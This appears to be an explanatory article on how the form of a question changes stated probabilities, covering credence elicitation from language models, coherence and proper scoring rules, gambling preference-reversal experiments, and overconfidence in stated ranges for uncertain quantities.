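# How the Form of a Question Changes Probability Judgments, in People and in Language Models

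## Credences, response modes and the test of consistency

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Weather forecasters and doctors state credences at work, and people increasingly ask for them from language models, the systems behind chatbots. Nobody can observe a credence directly, so someone has to ask for it, which is called elicitation. Every elicitation has a response mode, the form that the answer must take, such as a percentage, odds, a price, a choice or a date. When two forms are logically equivalent, the answers ought to match, but experiments since the 1960s have found that they often do not.

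### One belief, several questions

Suppose a city engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that an old bridge will close within ten years. The table lists some ways to ask about this belief, with the answer to each that would be consistent with it.

| Question | Consistent answer |
|---|---|
| What is the chance, in percent? | 20% |
| One chance in how many? | 1 in 5 |
| What are the odds against a closure? | 4 to 1 |
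| What is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the bridge closes in time? | $20 |
| A needless detour plan wastes $10,000. Lacking one when the bridge closes loses $90,000. Make the plan? | Yes |
| By when does the chance of a closure reach 20%? | Ten years from now |
| By when does it reach 50%? | About 31 years from now, if the risk is the same every year |

Percentages, frequencies and odds convert by arithmetic alone. A probability p is one chance in 1/p, and the odds against are (1 − p) to p. Converting a probability to a bet also requires finding the price that favors neither side. If the bridge has a 20% chance of closing, that price is $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if it closes. The buyer gains $80 if the bridge closes and loses $20 if it stays open, and 0.2 × 80 equals 0.8 × 20. The price divided by the payout is the betting quotient, which the Italian mathematician Bruno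 de Finetti identified with the degree of belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.

A choice between actions discloses less. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, set out the rule for decisions with two possible errors. Acting when the event does not happen costs c_FP (a false positive), and failing to act when it does happen costs c_FN (a false negative). With credence p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_FP and the expected cost of holding back is p × c_FN. These are equal at the threshold

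p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

and anyone who wants to keep expected costs down should act when p is at or above it. For the detour plan the threshold is 10,000/100,000, or 10%, so the engineer should make the plan. In one of the cases that Yamin and colleagues wrote, unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, which puts the threshold at 9.1%. They phrased every such problem in eight ways, among them an insurance policy, a bet, a traded contract and a sure payment set against a conditional one. The threshold stays the same in all eight and appears in none of them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give a similar set of equivalents: an instruction to act above a 33% chance, an instruction to count a missed event as twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet at 2:1 odds.

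An observer can learn from a single choice only whether the credence is above or below the threshold. Yamin and colleagues used five thresholds: 9.1%, 16.7%, 50%, 83.3% and 90.9%. The engineer should act at the two lowest and hold back at the other three. From those choices, an observer can tell only that the engineer's credence lies between 16.7% and 50%.

Dates need the most care. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked machine learning researchers two forms of question. A "fixed-years" question asks for the chance that something happens by a given year, and a "fixed-probability" question asks for the year by which the chance reaches a given level. Both ask about the same curve, which gives the probability that the event has happened by each date, but they usually ask about different points on it. The engineer's 20% within ten years fixes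 the date for 20% but not the date for 50%. If the risk is constant, the chance that the bridge is still open is multiplied by 0.8 each decade and falls to one half after about 31 years. An engineer who expects corrosion to speed up could name a much earlier year without contradiction. But year eight would be a contradiction, because the chance cannot be 50% after eight years and 20% after ten.

All these conversions depend on procedure invariance. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* presents it as part of a more general principle in theories of rational choice, that a person's order of preference should not depend on the description of the options or the method of elicitation. The best-known violation is the preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. For beliefs, procedure invariance means that logically equivalent questions should yield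 the same credence.

### Coherence and calibration

Procedure invariance is closely related to coherence, which requires a set of stated probabilities to follow the rules of probability. No probability may be negative, a certainty has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has credence 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. Someone who pays $0.51 for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and another $0.51 for a bet that returns $1 if it is false, spends $1.02 and is certain to get back exactly $1. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss for one side a Dutch book, and de Finetti proved that stated probabilities are coherent if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against them.

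This theorem can also be used to measure incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compute the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee against a set of stated probabilities. In one especially incoherent set of answers, a language model gave probability 0.4000 to a stock's next daily return falling in a band just below zero, 0.3833 to a band just above zero, and 0.8167 to the two bands together, although the separate probabilities add up to 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of a bet on each band and sells a third of a unit of a bet on the two together makes about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock does.

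*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten such rules. One is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to 1. Another is that the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, must equal the probability of both. A paraphrase rule applies procedure invariance to the wording of a claim by requiring that two statements get the same probability if they are true in exactly the same circumstances.

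The money in these examples is only a way to measure inconsistency. A real person can decline the bets or may never meet a bettor clever enough to exploit the inconsistency, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases in which a person has good reason to bet at odds that differ from their credence. So a Dutch book is better evidence that a person's answers conflict than that they will lose money.

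Calibration, unlike coherence, is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster can have either one without the other. For example, suppose it rains on ten of twenty days. Ana puts rain at 90% and a dry day at 10% every morning. Her numbers always add up to 100%, so she is coherent, but it rains on only half the days, so she is badly calibrated. Ben puts rain at 50% every morning. When someone asks him about a dry day instead, he checks the barometer and answers 60% on ten mornings and 40% on the other ten. It stays dry on six of the 60% days and four of the 40% days. Ben is calibrated, because every number he gives matches the frequency exactly, but he is incoherent, because his two answers for any one day add up to 110% or 90%.

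Andrews and Sarkar describe a more extreme case than Ana's, in which a forecaster is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. That forecaster is perfectly coherent, no matter how many questions anyone asks.

### A score that favors honest answers

To compare the accuracy of forecasters, or of formats, one needs a score. The standard one for yes-or-no events comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, whose worry was that forecasters found it easier to study the scoring system than the weather and shaded their forecasts to suit it. In its usual modern form the Brier score is

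(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so for rain and no rain the original score is twice as large and runs from 0 to 2.

Suppose a forecaster has credence q and reports p. The expected score is

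q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the report, and it reaches its minimum of zero when p = q. The engineer with a credence of 20% expects a score of 0.16 from answering honestly, 0.20 from rounding down to "impossible" and 0.25 from giving a noncommittal 50%.

*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines a scoring rule as proper if reporting their true belief minimizes a forecaster's expected penalty, and as strictly proper if every other report does worse. A reasonable-looking rule can easily fail this test. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of Skylar, a forecaster who believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. She receives a payment equal to the probability she gave to whatever happens. If she reports her true beliefs, she expects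 to earn 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sunshine, she expects to earn 0.70, so she has an incentive to exaggerate.

Other scoring rules are proper in a weaker sense. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that a score that only records whether the forecast fell on the right side of a threshold gives a forecaster no reason to lie, but cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side. With a threshold of 50%, forecasts of 20% and 40% always score the same. Choices have the same limitation. The Brier score does distinguish between such forecasts, which helps explain the appeal of strictly proper rules outside weather forecasting. Economists use proper scoring rules to elicit beliefs, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

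### Three routes to a language model's probability

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write text, the system draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Researchers have three common ways of getting a probability for a claim from such a model. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate them with the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*.

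A researcher can estimate a language model's credence in a claim from its token probabilities, by entering the claim followed by "True or False?" and looking up the probability of "True" as the next token. Some of the probability usually goes to irrelevant tokens, so researchers commonly keep only the permitted answers and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) describes this step for multiple-choice labels. If "True" has 0.60 and "False" has 0.20, the rescaled probability of "True" is 0.60/0.80, or 75%.

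One can ask the model to give a probability as a written number, called a verbalized probability. For example, the prompt might be "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and the model might write "75%".

A researcher can also sample many answers and count them, for example by asking 100 times, in separate conversations, who directed the film. If 95 answers name Fincher, the estimate for Fincher is 95%. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, the estimate for Fincher is 40%.

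The choice of method often depends on access to token probabilities. Many companies do not publish them, so *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) uses sampling and written numbers for such models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a method that combines written numbers with token probabilities. It starts the model's written number with "0." and then reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 7 counts as 0.75. A model that gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.7 and the digit 8 a probability of 0.3 therefore gets 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.78.

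These routes can give different results, even for one model and one claim. Sampling answers and reading token probabilities must agree in the long run if the answer is a single token and the system samples from the unaltered distribution, because the share of sampled answers that are "Yes" then converges on the token probability of "Yes". But the user can alter the distribution by choosing a temperature, a number that sharpens it when below 1 and flattens it when above 1. If a model gives "Yes" 75% and "No" 25% at temperature 1, about 90 of 100 sampled answers will be "Yes" at temperature 0.5 and about 63 at temperature 2, although the model itself has not changed. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, with no unlikely tokens cut off, as the least arbitrary setting, but they see no established reason why the counts should reveal a credence.

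Written numbers are also random draws, so the next run may produce a different one. Token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is, whereas a credence is about a claim about the world. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, point out that the probability of an answer's tokens depends on all the text before them, so the same answer gets a different value after a bare question than after a prompt that also asks for a confidence rating. "The model's token probability" is therefore an incomplete description unless the prompt is given.

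### What a format experiment can establish

A format experiment holds the evidence fixed and varies the question. With people, the cleanest way to do this is to assign the question form at random. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave half its respondents fixed-years questions and the other half fixed-probability questions, and each person saw only one form throughout. If the two groups' implied forecasts differ by more than chance would explain, the form of the question caused the difference. This design cannot show whether any individual is inconsistent. Testing that requires the same person to answer both forms, and they may remember their first answer while giving the second.

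This is easier with language models because a researcher can ask each version of the question in a fresh conversation. But random variation between answers can look like an effect of format. Yamin and colleagues compare a belief stated alongside a decision with the average of five beliefs stated without one, and they calculate the gap that sampling noise alone would produce. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in both settings, their formula gives an average gap of about 4.4 points even when format has no effect, so only a larger gap counts as evidence of one.

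If one format really yields 20% where an equivalent one yields 40%, the two answers cannot both be right, and both may be far off. The comparison doesn't show which is closer to the truth. Grace and colleagues faced this problem with their two forms of the date question. They found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which form gives more accurate predictions, and averaged the two. That seems sensible without such guidance, though the average of a good answer and a bad one is worse than the good one.

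Known outcomes can show which form of the question gets more accurate answers. Over the twenty days, Ben's answers about rain have an average Brier score of 0.25 and his answers about dry days 0.24, so asking about dry days works slightly better, presumably because it prompts him to consult the barometer. Detecting a difference that small takes many resolved questions, and there are none for events decades away. Coherence can be checked without outcomes, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasting systems tended to have better Brier scores, yet Ana's answers are coherent and her score is 0.41, worse than both of Ben's.

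Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs. It is also disputed whether people have a stable credence behind their different answers. An outcome can settle which answer was more accurate, but not which one, if either, the respondent believed.

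## Gambling experiments in which choices contradict prices

Gambling experiments are a simple way to test procedure invariance because the experimenter states the odds. Participants choose between two bets and also put a price on each. If both answers reflected a single order of preference, participants would put the higher price on the bet they chose, but very often they put the lower price on it.

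### The first experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets with almost the same expected value (the average result over many plays). In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

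The two psychologists had found that choices between bets depended mostly on the probabilities, while prices depended mostly on the amounts of money. They therefore expected many people to choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. This is the standard preference reversal. In the opposite reversal, a person chooses the long shot but puts a higher price on the safer bet.

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between a safer bet and a long shot in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Of these students, 127 (73%) asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safer bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it. The students also rated the strength of each preference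 from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). Choices of the safer bet averaged 3.10 when the students' prices later contradicted them and 3.06 when the prices confirmed them, so the students did not seem to be indifferent between the bets. Their prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above expected value, while their prices for the safer bets averaged 7 cents below it.

People usually ask more when selling a bet than they would pay to buy it, so buying prices should reduce the excess. In the second experiment, 66 students named the most they would pay to play each bet in 49 pairs. Their prices for long shots fell to slightly below expected value and standard reversals became less common, but 46 of the 66 still made standard reversals at a higher rate than opposite ones. Expected utility theory allows some reversals with buying prices, because someone who has paid for a bet ends up with less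 money than someone who got it free, but it allows none with selling prices, where reversals were more common.

The larger set of bets also let Lichtenstein and Slovic see which features of the bets affected choices and which affected prices. Students chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safer bet did. Losses made no such difference to prices. More students put a higher price on the long shot when its prize was larger relative to the safer bet's (a correlation of 0.55 across the pairs), but this ratio had almost no relation to their choices (−0.03).

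Real money and careful instruction did not remove the effect. In the third experiment, fourteen students came one at a time, played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. They made every choice and set every price three times, and only the last answer was binding. A procedure published by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak in 1964 gave them a reason to set honest prices. The owner of a bet names a selling price, and a random draw then sets an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the owner sells at the offered amount. Otherwise the owner plays the bet. Someone who values a bet at $4 but asks for $6 will miss an offer of $5, and someone who asks for $2 may have to sell for $3, so it is best to name the true value. Six of the fourteen students still made the standard reversal every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five others did so sometimes.

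Afterwards the experimenter urged eleven students whose choices had contradicted their prices to reconsider. If they resisted, the experimenter described a money pump, in which the experimenter would sell them the long shot at their own price, swap it for the safer bet they said they preferred, and buy that bet back at the lower price they had put on it. The students would then be back where they started, minus the difference between the two prices, and the cycle could begin again. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything. One student said that looking at the odds when choosing and at the points when pricing "gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

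Could careless answers explain all this? Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which a person truly prefers the safer bet with probability p and makes random errors in both tasks. Let a be the share of cases in which the choice and the prices both favor the safer bet, d the share in which both favor the long shot, b the share of standard reversals and c the share of opposite ones. The model implies that

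p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)]

The shares in the first experiment were a = 0.085, b = 0.425, c = 0.031 and d = 0.459, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so no value of p fits. The other two experiments also gave impossible values. In the nearest possible case, p = 0.5, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common, but standard reversals outnumbered opposite ones by almost 14 to 1. This rules out errors that are equally likely in both directions, but not the kind of noise proposed in later explanations, which raises the price of a long shot more often than it lowers it.

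### A casino replication and a skeptical test

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, moved the experiment to the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran it. Volunteers bought 250 chips, worth between 5 and 25 cents each, and a complete game lasted one to four hours. Forty-four players, seven of whom worked as dealers in the city, finished 53 games. The biggest win was $83.50 and the biggest loss $82.75.

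The table sets the casino results for favorable bets beside the rates that follow from the 1971 data.

| Participants | Type of price | Standard reversals, as a share of choices of the safer bet | Opposite reversals, as a share of choices of the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets | Selling | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets | Buying | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real play | Selling | 56% | 11% |
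| 44 casino players, real play | Selling | 81% | 10% |

Players may put high prices on long shots because they think asking for a lot is good bargaining, or because they enjoy playing and want to keep the bets. To test this, the casino game included unfavorable bets that were mirror images of the favorable ones, so that a small chance of a large win became a small chance of a large loss. Either motive would lead players to offer too little to get rid of such a bet, but they tended to offer too much. When players chose the bet with the large possible loss, they then valued the other bet more highly 76% of the time. The reverse contradiction occurred only 20% of the time when they chose the other bet. These percentages exclude about a third of the answers on unfavorable bets, mostly because players had put a positive price on one bet of the pair and a negative price on the other.

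In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals by using stronger incentives and stricter controls. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, report that the two expected these changes to remove the effect or at least greatly weaken it. One possible cause was hypothetical stakes. Another was an income effect, in which winnings from early bets change how a person values later ones. Paying participants for only one randomly selected round avoids this problem because winnings don't accumulate. The reversals continued nonetheless, according to Collins and James (2015) in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*.

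### Which answer is out of line?

A reversal shows that a person's answers conflict, but not why. The price of the long shot may be too high, or the price of the safer bet too low. Both prices may also be accurate, and the person's preferences circular. Regret theory, for example, allows a person to prefer the long shot to some sum of cash, the cash to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot.

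Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these possibilities by adding a sum of cash to each pair of bets. The procedure had four steps:

1. The participant chooses between the two bets.
2. The participant puts a price on each bet.
3. The participant chooses between each bet and a sum of cash that the experimenters fixed in advance.
4. The experimenters take the standard reversals in which the cash lies between the two prices, and check the prices against the choices involving cash.

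Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $7 and the long shot at $12. The cash amount is $9. If the prices are right, this person should prefer the long shot to the cash and the cash to the safer bet. The person's choices between each bet and the cash can combine in four ways.

| Long shot or $9? | Safer bet or $9? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Cash | The prices fit, and the preferences run in a circle |
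| Cash | Cash | The long shot is overpriced |
| Long shot | Safer bet | The safer bet is underpriced |
| Cash | Safer bet | The long shot is overpriced and the safer bet underpriced |

Tversky and colleagues also changed the method of payment, because some economists had objected that the random offers in the Becker procedure can distort prices if people violate the independence axiom, the rule that mixing two options with the same third option should not change which of the two is better. The new method had no offers. Chance decided whether participants played the bet they had chosen from a pair or the one they had priced higher, so only the order of the prices mattered.

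Reversals remained common under this scheme, with 45% standard reversals and 4% opposite ones. Of the 620 response patterns the test could diagnose, only 10% were circular, 65.5% came from overpricing the long shot alone, and 24.5% involved underpricing the safer bet, with or without overpricing the long shot. Tversky and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a failure of procedure invariance and that regret theory could not account for the results.

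### Why money counts for more in a price

Their explanation was scale compatibility, the tendency to give more weight to information expressed in the same units as the answer. People can easily turn a prize in dollars into a price in dollars, but they have to convert a probability first. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already suggested that people who price an attractive bet start from the prize and adjust downward too little. In the casino report they extended the idea beyond gambling, for example to a used-car buyer who gives too much weight to the asking price and too little to the mileage when making an offer.

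A contingent weighting model makes this idea precise by allowing the weight of each attribute to depend on the response mode. In a simple version, a bet with probability P of winning a prize X has the score

log P + w log X

where w is the weight on money. This is the logarithm of P × Xʷ, so w is an exponent on the prize. The score ranks the bets and is not itself a price.

Take a safer bet with a 28/36 chance to win $10 and a long shot with a 3/36 chance to win $100. In base-10 logarithms, the probabilities are −0.109 and −1.079 and the prizes are 1 and 2. The scores are equal when

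−0.109 + w = −1.079 + 2w

which gives w ≈ 0.97. In other words, the long shot's prize is ten times as large and its chance of winning is 9.33 times smaller, and 10 to the power of 0.97 is 9.33. A person with a higher w favors the long shot, and a person with a lower w favors the safer bet. If w is 0.8 in choice and 1.1 in pricing, the result is a reversal:

| Task | Score of the safer bet | Score of the long shot | Favored bet |
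|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, w = 0.8 | −0.109 + 0.8 = 0.691 | −1.079 + 1.6 = 0.521 | Safer bet |
| Pricing, w = 1.1 | −0.109 + 1.1 = 0.991 | −1.079 + 2.2 = 1.121 | Long shot |

The weights 0.8 and 1.1 are illustrative, and any two weights on opposite sides of 0.97 would work. Someone whose weights are both below 0.97 will choose the safer bet and also price it higher, so the model allows that some people can be consistent on some pairs. But it implies that any reversals go in one direction, because an opposite reversal would require money to weigh more in choice than in pricing. One way to test the model is to have people answer in probabilities instead of dollars. Probability then becomes the compatible attribute, which should favor the safer bet.

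### Can noise explain the reversals?

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a proposal by MacCrimmon and Smith (1986) about how this could produce one-sided reversals. A person who is unsure what a bet is worth can name any amount up to the prize without being obviously wrong, which leaves much more room to overprice a long shot with a £50 prize than a safer bet with a £12 prize. Uncertain people will then overstate the value of the long shot more often, even if they have no bias toward money.

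Noise can also produce choices that look like circular preferences. In an example from Loomes and Pogrebna, 100 people value both bets at the same amount and are equally likely to choose either, but their choices about the long shot are noisier. The experimenters also offer cash worth somewhat more than that common value. Each person takes the long shot over the cash with probability 0.27, the cash over the safer bet with probability 0.93, and the safer bet over the long shot with probability 0.5. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 12 or 13 people whose choices form the standard circle, while the same calculation for the opposite circle gives two or three. An experimenter who asked each question once might well report a systematic violation of transitivity where there was none.

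Repeated questions avoid this problem. Loomes and Pogrebna gave 184 people a safer bet with an 80% chance of £12 and a long shot with a 25% chance of £50. Participants chose between each bet and a range of cash amounts, facing each choice four times with other questions in between. Loomes and Pogrebna inferred a person's value for a bet from the cash amount at which that person would take the bet half the time. Participants also stated a value for each bet four times by moving a slider, in a task that did not mention buying or selling.

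When the researchers used the values inferred from choices, only 13 people contradicted their own direct choices between the bets, 12 in the standard direction and one in the opposite. When they used the stated values, 117 people did so in the standard direction and one in the opposite. It is hard to attribute to noise that 85 people took the safer bet in all eight direct choices while valuing the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay. On average, people stated a value of £18.32 for the long shot, but the value inferred from their choices was £6.55. For the safer bet, the stated value averaged £8.87 and the inferred value £8.18.

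These results support the 1990 conclusion that the long shot's price is the main source of gambling reversals, but not the idea that people underprice the safer bet, which participants slightly overpriced. Loomes and Pogrebna also note that the earlier payment scheme rewarded only the order of the prices, so participants had no incentive to get the amounts right. "Overpriced" here means only priced above what the same person's choices imply. Loomes and Pogrebna do not claim that choices reveal the true preference.

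Noise may still be part of the explanation. Alós-Ferrer, Granić, Kern and Wagner (2016), in *Preference Reversals*, argue that imprecise values create reversals and that overpricing makes them one-sided. If so, reversals should be most common when two bets are close in value, and choices between such bets tend to take longer. In their first experiment, 141 students did take longer to choose the safer bet when their prices contradicted that choice than to make choices their prices confirmed. In a second experiment, people ranked the bets without any mention of prices, which greatly reduced reversals. The choices in the remaining reversals were still slow.

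### Answers in probabilities, and ranges of values

Collins and James changed the units of the answer and kept the rest of the task as similar as they could. Participants started with cash instead of a bet. Instead of naming a price, they named the lowest probability of winning a given prize at which they would trade the cash for the bet. A random draw then set the actual probability, and the trade took place only if it was higher than the probability they had named. Participants made fewer reversals with these probability answers than with money answers, and a model of noisy choice by Pavlo Blavatskyy could account for the remaining reversals. Collins and James conclude that response mode and noise together explain the effect. They also found that people who made more errors within a task sometimes reversed less between tasks, so a low rate of reversals does not by itself show good reasoning.

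Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, examined whether people know that their preferences are imprecise. They offered 175 students in China two bets, a 70% chance of ¥24 and a 25% chance of ¥80. In one part of the experiment, students compared each bet with various alternatives, and could either pay ¥0.10 to choose between the two themselves or let a computer choose at random for free. A student with a clear preference should pay, so the alternatives a student left to the computer give the range of values that the student considered comparable to the bet. About 65% of the students left the choice to the computer at least twice in one or more of the tasks. The range of cash values averaged 8% of expected value for the safer bet and 24% for the long shot, which is consistent with long shots being harder to value.

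Shi and colleagues tested whether this imprecision was large enough to cause the reversals by estimating how random each student's answers were and simulating the experiment a million times. In the actual experiment, when the students valued the bets in money, 42.9% made a standard reversal and 4.6% an opposite one, a total of 47.5% and a ratio of 9 to 1. If a single random process governed both choices and valuations, the simulations produced reversals in only about 10% to 26% of cases, with at most about three standard reversals for each opposite one. Separate processes for choice and valuation raised the total to between 40% and 43%, close to the actual figure, but the ratio was still only about 4 to 1. A single random process therefore explains too few reversals, and even separate processes do not fully explain why standard reversals were so much more common than opposite ones.

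The students also stated what chance of winning ¥100 would be as good as each bet. This time only 9.1% made a standard reversal and 20% made an opposite one, so opposite reversals were now more common. An earlier experiment by Butler and Loomes found the same pattern using the same bets in Australian dollars. Scale compatibility predicts this change, since probabilities should weigh more when the answer is a probability. MacCrimmon and Smith's reasoning about imprecise values also predicts it, so the result doesn't separate the two theories.

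Shi and colleagues found far more reversals than Loomes and Pogrebna, although both obtained values from choices between a bet and cash. The order of the questions may be one reason. Loomes and Pogrebna mixed choices about different bets together, whereas Shi and colleagues gave the Chinese students a series of choices that closed in on the value of one bet, starting from the middle of its possible range. The middle was ¥40 for the long shot and ¥12 for the safer bet, so the series may have suggested a higher value for the long shot. If so, a series of choices can affect valuations much as asking for a price does.

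### A different diagnosis for delayed payments

Tversky and colleagues found similar reversals when the options were guaranteed payments at different times. People chose a smaller payment that came sooner, but put a higher immediate cash value on a larger one that came later. In the 1990 test, the researchers again attributed most of the reversals they could classify to overpricing, this time of the later payment.

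Li and Loomes (2022) dispute this in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*. In the delay experiment, the test classified only 104 of 296 reversals, because the cash amount had to lie between a person's two prices. It also had no category for someone who overprices both options. Suppose a person prefers the sooner payment in a direct choice, but their choices against cash imply values of £875 for the sooner payment and £925 for the later one. These preferences are circular, because the person would choose £900 over the sooner payment and the later payment over £900. Now suppose the same person overprices the payments, at £1,150 and £1,250. The test uses only cash amounts between those two prices, such as £1,200, which the person prefers to either payment. It therefore classifies the person as overpricing the later payment, and misses both the circularity and the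 overpricing of the sooner one.

To see how often this happens, Li and Loomes repeated each question four times, using hypothetical payments of £1,600 in 18 months and £2,500 in five years. Among the 102 people they could analyze, stated values produced 47 standard reversals and one opposite reversal. Values inferred from repeated choices against cash still produced 38 standard reversals and two opposite ones. When the researchers ignored differences of £25 or less, 29 standard reversals and one opposite reversal remained. Many people's choices really were circular, then, unlike in the gambling experiments, where the same approach removed most reversals. People also stated higher values for both payments than their choices implied, averaging £1,245 against £879 for the sooner payment and £1,500 against £892 for the later one.

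The mistake may be in people's choices, which are perhaps too impatient, rather than in their stated values. Turning down cash now for a later payment is like making an investment, so each value implies a yearly rate of return. Li and Loomes calculate that the stated values imply 18.2% for the sooner payment and 10.8% for the later one. The values from choices imply 49.1% and 22.9%, which seem high next to ordinary returns.

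### What survives

People favor long shots much more when they price bets in money than when they choose between them, and neither real stakes nor repeated questions have eliminated the difference. Most of it arises because people overprice the long shot relative to their choices. Circular preferences seem to matter little for gambles and considerably more for delayed payments. Responses are noisy, probably more so for long shots, but the 117 to 1 result is too lopsided to come from noise that affects choices and prices equally. The case for scale compatibility in particular is weaker than the case for some effect of response mode, because anchoring on the prize makes many of the same predictions.

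The size of the discrepancy is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a credence from a betting quotient (price divided by payout). Loomes and Pogrebna's participants knew that the long shot had a 25% chance of paying £50. Their average stated value of £18.32 would imply a credence of 37%, and the £6.55 inferred from their choices would imply 13%. A dislike of risk could explain the figure below 25%, but not the one above it.

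## Experiments on uncertain quantities: stating a range or judging a range

Questions about unknown numbers have a right answer, whereas a gamble has no true value that could show whether a person's choice or price is the mistaken one. A researcher can ask about the population of Burma in several formats, look up the figure and see which format gets more realistic statements of uncertainty. People who state a range that they are 90% sure contains the number are usually far too confident. They do much better when they judge the probability that the number lies in a range someone else chose.

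### Five questions about one number

*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) gives the example of someone who is 25% sure that Burma has at most 25 million people and 75% sure that it has at most 60 million. The two population figures are quantiles, meaning that the person assigns a given probability to the true number being at or below each one. The table shows how this person should answer in each format.

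| Format | Question | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| State a range | Between which two figures are you 50% sure the population lies, with equal chances of a miss on either side? | 25 and 60 million |
| State a quantile | Which figure are you 75% sure the population does not exceed? | 60 million |
| Judge a range | What is the chance that the population is between 25 and 60 million? | 50% |
| Judge a limit ("full-range" format) | What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that it is above 60 million? | 25% |
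| Choose and rate ("half-range" format) | Is it above or below 60 million, and how sure are you, from 50% to 100%? | Below, 75% |

A 90% range runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. In the half-range format, the respondent often chooses between two items, such as two countries when asked which has more people, and 50% confidence means a pure guess.

Researchers measure overconfidence as the average stated probability minus the share of correct answers. When people state ranges, the experimenter sets the probability in advance, and the share correct is the proportion of ranges that contain the true number, called the hit rate. Someone whose 80% ranges have a hit rate of 30% is overconfident by 50 percentage points.

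### Low hit rates for stated ranges

In *Predicting Overprecision in Range Estimation*, Kaesler, Welsh and Semmler (2016) asked 49 people 20 questions about geography, sport, business and history. For each question, people gave an 80% range, meaning one they were 80% sure contained the true number. Only about 30% of the ranges did. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024), 90% ranges contained the true number 30% to 35% of the time on average. Hansson and colleagues report that even when people are 100% sure of their ranges, often only about 40% contain the true number.

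Other formats produce much less overconfidence. Hansson and colleagues reproduce a comparison from Juslin and Persson (2002) in which overconfidence was extreme for stated ranges, marginal in the full-range format and close to zero in the half-range format. They also cite Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999), who found the same contrast between stated ranges and judgments about a single limit, and Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), who report it in *Overconfidence*.

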